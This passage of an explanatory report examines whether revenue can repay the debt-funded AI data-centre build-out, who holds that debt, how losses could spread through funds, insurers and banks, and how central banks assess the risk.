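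$333 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) ≈ $31 billion for the buildings and power supply.

The total is about $194 billion a year. Customers have to pay more than that, because AI companies also have to cover electricity, staff, research and marketing. If half of revenue is left to pay for the data centres (a 50% margin), $1 trillion of data centres must bring in about $388 billion a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

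| Assumption | Yearly payments | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year equipment, 7% return, 50% margin | $194 billion | $388 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $285 billion | $571 billion |
| Equipment lasts six years | $171 billion | $343 billion |
| Return of 10% | $215 billion | $430 billion |
| Margin of 30% | $194 billion | $647 billion |
| Margin of 70% | $194 billion | $277 billion |

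The margin and the life of the equipment affect the revenue needed much more than the interest rate does. If the equipment lasted three years, investors wanted a 10% return and the margin were 30%, the revenue needed would be just over $1 trillion a year. With a six-year life, a 7% return and a 70% margin, it would be about $245 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $54 billion in the spring of 2026, roughly a seventh of the $388 billion. The five largest hyperscalers will have invested about $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026. If two-thirds of that is for AI, the AI share will require about $310 billion of revenue a year. Some of that revenue can come from other AI developers, from businesses that rent chips directly, and from the hyperscalers' own products, such as better-targeted advertising.

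Revenue growth could close the gap fairly soon. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If the two developers' combined revenue tripled every year, it would reach $388 billion in about 22 months. Doubling every year would take a little under three years. But if the computing equipment earned nothing for its first two years, unpaid interest would build up and the company would have only three years left to repay the debt, so the yearly payments on the equipment would rise from $163 billion to about $291 billion.

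Amazon's figures are more encouraging. On the same assumptions, the $128 billion it invested in 2025 would require about $50 billion of extra revenue a year, and its cloud revenue grew by about that much in the year to September 2026. Some of the investment went on warehouses, so the cloud business would need to bring in less than the full $50 billion. But Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, which would require another $85 billion a year, so its cloud business would have to grow faster in dollar terms than it has so far.

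Revenue per gigawatt gives a less favourable answer. At $41 billion a gigawatt, $1 trillion pays for about 24 gigawatts, so each gigawatt has to bring in nearly $16 billion a year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in January 2026 that the company had ended 2025 with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion and about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity. That is between $10 billion and $11 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of the required amount. OpenAI was also far from keeping half of its revenue to pay for data centres. It used much of its capacity to develop new models and serve free users, so it could earn more per gigawatt by charging more of those users or showing them advertisements.

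### The case for repayment and the case against

Optimists can argue that supply limits AI revenue more than demand does, since chips are scarce and sales have still grown at a rate few large businesses have ever matched. The companies investing the most also see their customers' orders before anyone else. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) treats the scale of investment as evidence about future growth. If the investors are right, today's debt will be small relative to AI revenue in 2030. Even if they are wrong, the hyperscalers can stop building and repay their own bonds from their other businesses.

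This argument is strong for Alphabet's bonds and much weaker for a loan to a neocloud. Heavy investment is also limited evidence of future demand, because telecoms executives invested heavily too, and some of them had good information about their own customers. Each company may have correctly predicted that traffic would grow but failed to allow for its competitors' new cables.

The European Central Bank set out much of the pessimistic case in November. It counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Anthropic, and wrote that the rapid shift towards debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". According to Lichtenberg, the similarities it found to 2008 include loans that outlast the assets they paid for. The bank also argued that when chip makers finance their customers, this inflates the expected revenue of both.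 If earnings disappoint, the companies would gradually have to recognise more of the hidden debt on their balance sheets, and their credit ratings would suffer.

On this view, current sales are a poor test because investors are paying for part of them. An AI developer that sells a service for less than it costs to provide will attract plenty of customers, and its spending on computing will keep data centres full. Once investors want a profit, it has to raise its prices or buy less computing. The required revenue also keeps growing. On the assumptions above, a $10.3 trillion build-out would need about $4 trillion a year, an eighth of current US GDP, if all of it were in use at once. The actual requirement would be lower because companies would retire the first chips before the last ones arrived. Customers outside the United States would also pay part of it.

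Chips are scarce and sales are growing, so demand is probably real. But revenue is still well below what the investment requires, and the debts fall due whether or not it catches up. Global Rift's title identifies the problem as payback rather than demand, which fits this evidence. A two-year delay in revenue could hurt lenders to the weaker companies as much as a permanent shortfall.

### How lenders can lose when the technology succeeds

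Internet traffic kept growing after the telecoms crash, and companies such as Netflix later built large businesses on cheap data. Much of the benefit went to people who had not paid for the cables. The network company Global Crossing owed about $12 billion, and its original lenders took losses when bankruptcy wiped out most of that debt. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million in 2003. In 2011 Level 3, another network company, agreed to buy all of it for about $3 billion, including debt.

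Competition could have the same effect in AI. If the price of a task fell by 90% and customers used AI five times as much, they would be much better off, but the companies' revenue would halve. A data centre that cost $10 billion might then be worth $3 billion. Its lenders would take a large loss, and a new owner who paid $3 billion could run it at a profit while charging the lower price.

Lenders also gain little if AI does better than expected. A bond that pays 6% still pays 6% if the borrower's profits rise tenfold, while the extra profit goes to shareholders. A lender can be right about the technology and still lose money if the borrower took on too much debt or built too early.

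## Who holds the debt, and how losses could spread

When a borrower defaults, whoever owns its debt takes the loss. Most AI debt belongs to institutions that invest other people's money, such as bond funds, pension funds, insurers and banks. A loss is most likely to spread when the holder has itself borrowed heavily, or when its investors can demand cash at short notice.

### Who owns the debt

Bond funds, pension funds and insurers buy much of the highly rated debt, including the hyperscalers' own bonds. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that developers borrow against big technology companies' leases, and that the riskier slices of that debt go to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private-debt vehicles. EconoTimes reports that these investors also own some of the equity, which absorbs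 losses before any debt does.

| Holder | Typical AI debt | How fast the holder's own funding can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Bond mutual funds | Hyperscaler bonds; high-yield funds buy bonds from neoclouds and developers | Any business day |
| Pension funds | Long, highly rated bonds and some private loans | Over decades |
| Life insurers | Highly rated bonds, private placements and some riskier debt | Usually slowly, since policyholders often pay a charge to leave early |
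| Business development companies and similar funds | Loans to developers and neoclouds | Often up to 5% of the fund each quarter |
| Hedge funds | Bonds and derivatives, often bought with borrowed money | Within days, if their lenders lose confidence |
| Banks | Construction loans, credit lines and loans to the funds above | At once for many deposits, though the government insures most small ones |

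A single fund's stake is often small. In August 2026, CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million made up slightly more than 1.6% of the Fidelity Convertible Securities Fund (Schmedders 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). If CoreWeave repaid nothing, savers in that fund would lose about $1.60 of every $100. CDPQ, which manages public pensions in Quebec, joined the $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave that Blackstone and Magnetar led in 2024.

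Schmedders warns that apparently separate investments depend on the same few technology companies. A saver might own Meta's shares through an index fund and Hyperion's bonds through a pension. When S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, it also gave one to the vehicles that had borrowed for Hyperion and El Paso, although different investment firms own most of each campus.

The debt also changes hands quickly. Pimco's funds bought about $18 billion of Hyperion's debt in October 2025 and $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026. Schmedders reports that Pimco had cut both positions by about half by late October 2026, before prices fell further. Only large institutions can buy Hyperion's bonds, and Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds* lists pension funds, insurers and hedge funds among them. Some of the debt Pimco sold probably went to such investors, at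 prices that left them less protected against a fall.

### Life insurers

Life insurers, which had $11.2 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, seldom have to sell in a hurry because they owe their policyholders money over decades. Their weak point is leverage. *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 report, put leverage at the largest life insurers well into the top quarter of its historical range. It also found that life insurers had steadily bought more assets that were risky and hard to sell over the previous decade.

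Carlino, Foley-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found in *Life Insurers' Role in the Intermediation Chain of Public and Private Credit* that the share of life insurers' main investment accounts exposed to corporate debt below investment grade has roughly doubled since the 2007–09 financial crisis. Insurers buy some of this debt directly. They also invest in business development companies and in vehicles that bundle loans together, so an insurer may be exposed to a data-centre developer it has never dealt with.

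Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, and has put $5 billion into risky AI debt. If that debt loses 30% of its value, the insurer loses $1.5 billion, which is 1.5% of its assets but almost 19% of its capital. It could still pay its policyholders, but it might have to raise money or stop buying risky debt from any borrower, including those outside AI.

Some of the risk has also moved out of regulators' view. Berry (2026) reports in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* that life insurers, which US states supervise, have transferred long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and to their own subsidiaries. The worry is that state officials can't easily check whether enough money backs the policies. This applies to private credit as a whole, which includes AI loans.

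### Funds that limit withdrawals

Some business development companies trade on a stock exchange, where investors can sell their shares to someone else. Others are unlisted and buy back shares themselves, commonly up to 5% of the total each quarter. In March 2026, investors in BlackRock's HPS Corporate Lending Fund asked to withdraw about 9.3%, and the fund kept to its 5% limit. An investor who had asked for $10,000 would have received about $5,400 and had to wait for the rest.

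Funds were still limiting withdrawals in the autumn, as 樊 reports, but AI data centres were not the main cause. Early in 2026, many investors feared that AI would take business from the software companies that private credit funds had lent to. The same funds could therefore lose money on software loans if AI succeeds and on data-centre loans if it disappoints.

The limits protect a fund from having to sell its loans at whatever price it can get. But a fund that pays out 5% every quarter and attracts no new money still shrinks by almost a fifth in a year, before any profit. It then has to make fewer new loans, including to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

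### What a 5% loss would mean for the banks

By the Fed's count, the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. A credit line to Microsoft therefore counts in the same way as a loan for a half-built data-centre campus, though the bank is far less likely to lose money on the credit line.

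The eight largest US banks had roughly $1 trillion of common equity tier 1 capital, the shareholders' money that regulators regard as best able to absorb losses, at the end of 2025, according to their accounts. A 5% loss on the AI exposure would cost about $50 billion, or 5% of that capital. These banks earned more than $150 billion in 2025, so the loss would equal about four months of profit. The Fed's group may include more than eight banks, in which case it has more capital.

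| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | A 5% loss on $1 trillion of exposure |
| About $100 billion | A 10% loss, close to what US high-yield bonds lost to defaults in 2002 |
| $300 billion | Paper losses on US banks' securities at the end of 2025 |
| About $550 billion | Losses that 22 large banks suffered on paper in the Fed's 2025 stress test |
| About $1 trillion | Common equity tier 1 capital of the eight largest US banks |

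An average loss of 5% would mean much larger losses on the weaker borrowers' debt. If that debt made up a third of the exposure and all other borrowers repaid in full, the loss on it would be 15%.

Banks can't use all their capital to absorb losses, because regulators restrict dividends and bonuses when it falls too low. Suppose the eight banks' capital equals 13% of their risk-weighted assets (loans and investments adjusted for how risky they are) and the requirement averages 11%. They would have about $150 billion more than required. A $50 billion loss would use up a third of that, and the banks would still meet their requirements. A bank that had lent heavily to one failed developer could do much worse than the average.

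Banks also lend to the funds that lend to AI companies. The Fed found in May that banks' loan commitments to other financial firms had reached $2.6 trillion at the end of 2025. About a quarter of that, $650 billion, was for private equity firms, business development companies and private credit funds, and this part had grown 17% in a year. It overlaps with the $1 trillion of AI exposure, so the two amounts shouldn't be added.

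A bank that lends to such a fund has a large cushion. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, writes that business development companies typically owe about one dollar for every dollar of their shareholders' money. A fund with $2 billion of loans and $1 billion of debt could lose half the value of its loans before its own lenders lost anything.

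The fund would stop lending much sooner. US law generally bars these companies from taking on new debt once they owe more than twice their shareholders' money. If the $2 billion of loans fell in value by a quarter, the fund would have $1.5 billion of loans, $1 billion of debt and $500 million left for shareholders, putting it exactly at the limit. The bank would still be safe, but the fund could no longer borrow to make new loans.

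### How losses could spread, step by step

Trouble could begin with weak AI revenue or higher interest rates. Higher rates reduce the value of fixed-rate assets and raise businesses' debt costs, and the Federal Reserve noted in May that losses on those assets could make lenders supply less credit. Schmedders adds that trouble could begin without a large customer defaulting. If Meta or Microsoft only cut its spending plans, investors would expect developers to collect less rent and chipmakers to receive fewer orders, and would mark down the shares and debt of both.

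There is good evidence that prices fall together in this way. By mid-November 2026, companies supplying the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of stock-market value since June. Bond prices also fell as companies sold more debt. But in November the Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited, although existing weaknesses had amplified some market moves since July.

Companies could then have to pay out on their guarantees. This is still conjecture, since Nvidia had paid nothing under its $118 billion of guarantees by late October. Some payments would also not fall due for years. Meta's lease at Hyperion starts in 2029 and Meta can first leave four years later, so a slump in 2027 would not by itself make it pay. Payments under guarantees on chip prices could fall due sooner if a borrower defaulted and its lenders sold the chips. Investors might also sell a guarantor's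 bonds as soon as they expected it to have to pay.

Falling prices could then lead investors to withdraw from funds. Investors withdrew from private credit funds in 2026 without a recession, and withdrawals could be much faster at bond funds that let investors withdraw daily. In March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread, investors took more than $200 billion out of US bond mutual funds. Corporate bond prices dropped sharply until the Fed promised to buy some of the bonds.

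Borrowed money makes forced sales larger. Suppose a hedge fund has $1 billion of its own and borrows $4 billion to buy $5 billion of bonds. If the bonds fall by 5%, the fund's own money shrinks to $750 million. To get back to its original leverage of five to one, it has to sell $1 billion of bonds into a falling market, cutting its holdings from $4.75 billion to $3.75 billion.

Market intelligence suggests that hedge funds reducing their leverage helped push up French government bond yields in 2026, according to the Bank of England. That market is unrelated to AI, and the effects on other government bonds were limited. It is less certain that AI losses could cause wider selling, because much of hedge funds' leverage supports trades in government bonds and interest-rate derivatives. But a fund with large losses on AI shares might still sell its government bonds to raise cash.

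There is less evidence that AI losses would reduce lending to unrelated companies. European borrowers outside technology saw little change in their costs up to August 2026. Refinancing may be a harder test, because loans for buildings started in 2025 will fall due between about 2028 and 2030. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) warned that lenders might have less credit to offer by then. It quotes a note by Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, who warned of a glut that could make some data centres uneconomic and bankrupt some of their owners.

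The economy could suffer even if every bank stayed sound. If US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings fell to its pre-boom average, it would drop by about 1.2% of GDP. US output would fall by less, because the country imports much of the equipment. Lower share prices would also make households poorer. But Furman found that people had not raised their spending much as share prices rose, so they would have less reason to cut back sharply.

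### Barr's argument about hidden risk

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Governor Michael Barr expressed concern that investors will sell more when they can't tell who has lost money (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). Complex financing can make a sell-off worse because, in words Lichtenberg quotes, "it is hard to know where risk resides".

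If one of ten $10 billion funds loses $2 billion on a failed data centre, and everyone knows which one, its investors take the loss and the other nine funds carry on. But if nobody knows which fund lost the money, cautious investors may withdraw from all ten. If they ask for 10% of their money, the funds have to find $10 billion because of a $2 billion loss.

Even the Fed has had trouble working out who owes what. In May it said it had used new data to reclassify some borrowers, which raised its estimate of banks' commitments to private equity and private credit at the end of 2025 by $261 billion, to about $650 billion. The old method would have missed around 40% of that total. Banks know their own borrowers, but outsiders have to rely on estimates like these. Six days before Barr's speech, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that complex AI financing made it harder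 to judge whether the other party to a deal could pay, according to EconoTimes.

When private loans have no market price, a panic can also spread more slowly, because investors don't see a price fall and a fund may reduce its stated value only gradually. But investors who suspect that a fund is overstating the value of its loans have a reason to leave early, while it is still paying them at the higher value, which leaves more of the loss to those who stay.

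Barr also described how suppliers and customers depend on each other. The large cloud companies and chip makers have more than $100 billion of equity investments in AI developers and cloud start-ups, EconoTimes reports. These stakes are small relative to the suppliers' balance sheets but essential to the companies that receive the money. Those companies will eventually need paying customers instead. Barr also raised the concern that traders using AI models may behave like a herd, according to Reuters. If the models reacted to bad news in the same way, the traders could all sell at once.

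Barr's overall judgement was more moderate than headlines about $3 trillion implied. He was less worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital. The hyperscalers' cumulative investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of the telecoms companies from 1995 onwards. He worried more about hedge funds having to sell quickly after a sharp reversal, and about weaker growth if AI returns disappointed.

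### Where the central banks differ

The central banks agree that AI finance is hard to follow, but they differ on how much damage it could do. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) gave the starkest warning in its June 2026 annual report, which said an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis, according to Constantin (2026), in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*. Constantin writes that the BIS is also concerned about circular deals and about borrowers who pledge assets to lenders without clearly disclosing it. A new lender who doesn't know about an earlier pledge may find that someone else has first claim on assets such as chips. The BIS also worried about AI money passing through loosely regulated private credit, according to Wu (2026), in *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*.

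Its economists had been calmer in January, when Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that risks to financial stability "appear moderate", though they noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. The difference may be partly because the January bulletin gave the economists' own views. Borrowing had also grown quickly since then. In October the institution published the bulletin by Eren on the structures and spillovers of AI credit.

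The European Central Bank (ECB) sees less danger to banks than to other investors. In his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić treats euro-area banks as having no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, though they could still suffer through their links with funds and insurers. The review describes how several types of investment could lose value together while higher leverage and withdrawals leave some funds short of cash.

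The Bank of England is more concerned that several problems could strike at once. It found that the links created by AI finance make stress increasingly likely to spread from one market to another. Conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices, and heavy government debts had left many countries less able to respond to a shock. An AI slump on its own might be manageable, but it would be harder to contain during a sell-off in government bonds.

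In October the Kansas City Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks, published *Beyond Valuations*, which argues that the financial risks go beyond a short-term mispricing of assets and may involve lasting structural changes. If so, a recovery in AI shares would not remove the risk.

Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. Credit markets could fall as far as they did in 2008 and cause big losses for pension funds and insurers without making banks fail. The ECB's judgement about euro-area banks is also weak evidence about American banks, which lend much more to AI companies. The evidence up to November best supports the view that the main danger lies with funds and insurers, and that banks are exposed mainly through their loans to them.

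### Why a bust need not become another 2008

Furman mainly argues that lenders today know they are taking a risk. Before 2008, many investors worried about house prices but few doubted the top-rated securities that banks had built from mortgages. Firms used those securities as collateral for overnight loans, and some had borrowed 30 or 40 times their own money. When the securities turned out to be unsafe, lenders stopped making the overnight loans and the firms had to sell at once. Lenders to AI projects have mostly made long-term loans with money they don't have to repay the next day.

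The prices of the weakest borrowers' debt support his view. Furman reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds paid 9.6% at issue and yielded about 15% in November. Insuring its debt against default cost about 12% a year. At those prices, lenders are paid to take a substantial risk of losing money, somewhat as shareholders are.

US households are also financially stronger than before the last crisis. Their debt has fallen from about 98% of GDP at its 2008 peak to 66%, and their debt payments have dropped from 16% of income to 11%. Some people would probably lose their jobs in an AI slump, but fewer of them would be close to losing their homes.

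Not every lender is nervous, which weakens the argument. Overall corporate bond spreads were still below their long-run median in November. Buyers of highly rated project debt expected safety, but their margin for error can be small. Schmedders cites an estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh that Hyperion will have $1.12 of cash available for every $1 of debt payments. If that cash fell by 11%, Hyperion would have nothing to spare. Meta's rent makes such a fall unlikely while Meta stays, so the lenders are relying heavily on one company.

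Furman accepts that the risk is growing. The five largest AI spenders used about half of their operating cash flow for capital investment in 2024 and 95% over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that investment in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. He still thinks losses are unlikely to spread as they did in 2008, and the low leverage at private credit funds is a good reason to agree.

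In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" economic risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A treasury secretary has a reason to reassure markets, so his remarks are weaker evidence than the banks' capital figures.

### What the authorities are doing

The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year, and those tests cover their AI exposures. It estimates each bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession and uses the result to help set how much capital the bank must hold. In June 2025 the Fed also examined the effects of trouble at non-bank lenders during a severe recession, and of the failure of five large hedge funds. It found that the large banks could withstand both. AI borrowing has grown a great deal since then, and the Fed's tests don't cover insurers or private credit funds themselves.

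The AI scenarios that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, announced on 16 November are a newer effort. Besides a boom and a disappointment, Lichtenberg points to a scenario in which attackers use AI against critical infrastructure. The work may help the Fed decide, for example, whether an AI slump would call for lower interest rates, but it does not require any bank to hold more capital.

The Bank of England has looked further outside the banking system. In December 2025 it launched an exercise with private equity and private credit managers, the banks that lend to them and the institutions that invest in their funds. Each firm works out what it would do in a severe global downturn, and the Bank then examines what happens if they all act at once. For example, a fund might plan to sell loans to an insurer that also plans to sell. Neither would discover the conflict by testing itself alone. The Bank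 planned to publish its final results in early 2027.

In its review, the ECB calls for system-wide rules for investment funds and other non-bank financial firms, to keep markets working when many funds need cash at the same time. Regulators usually check whether a fund can meet its own withdrawals. Under a system-wide approach, they would also check who could buy the assets if several funds had to sell.

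Better disclosure would address Barr's concern more directly. Since the end of 2024, US banks with at least $10 billion of assets have had to break down their loans to non-bank lenders by type, which helps outsiders see how much goes to private equity funds or to business lenders. The breakdown doesn't show which of those loans ultimately pay for data centres. Large technology companies disclose the maximum they could owe under some guarantees. Investors would also need to know when each guarantee falls due and what would trigger it, but outsiders can't see the full terms for Hyperion.
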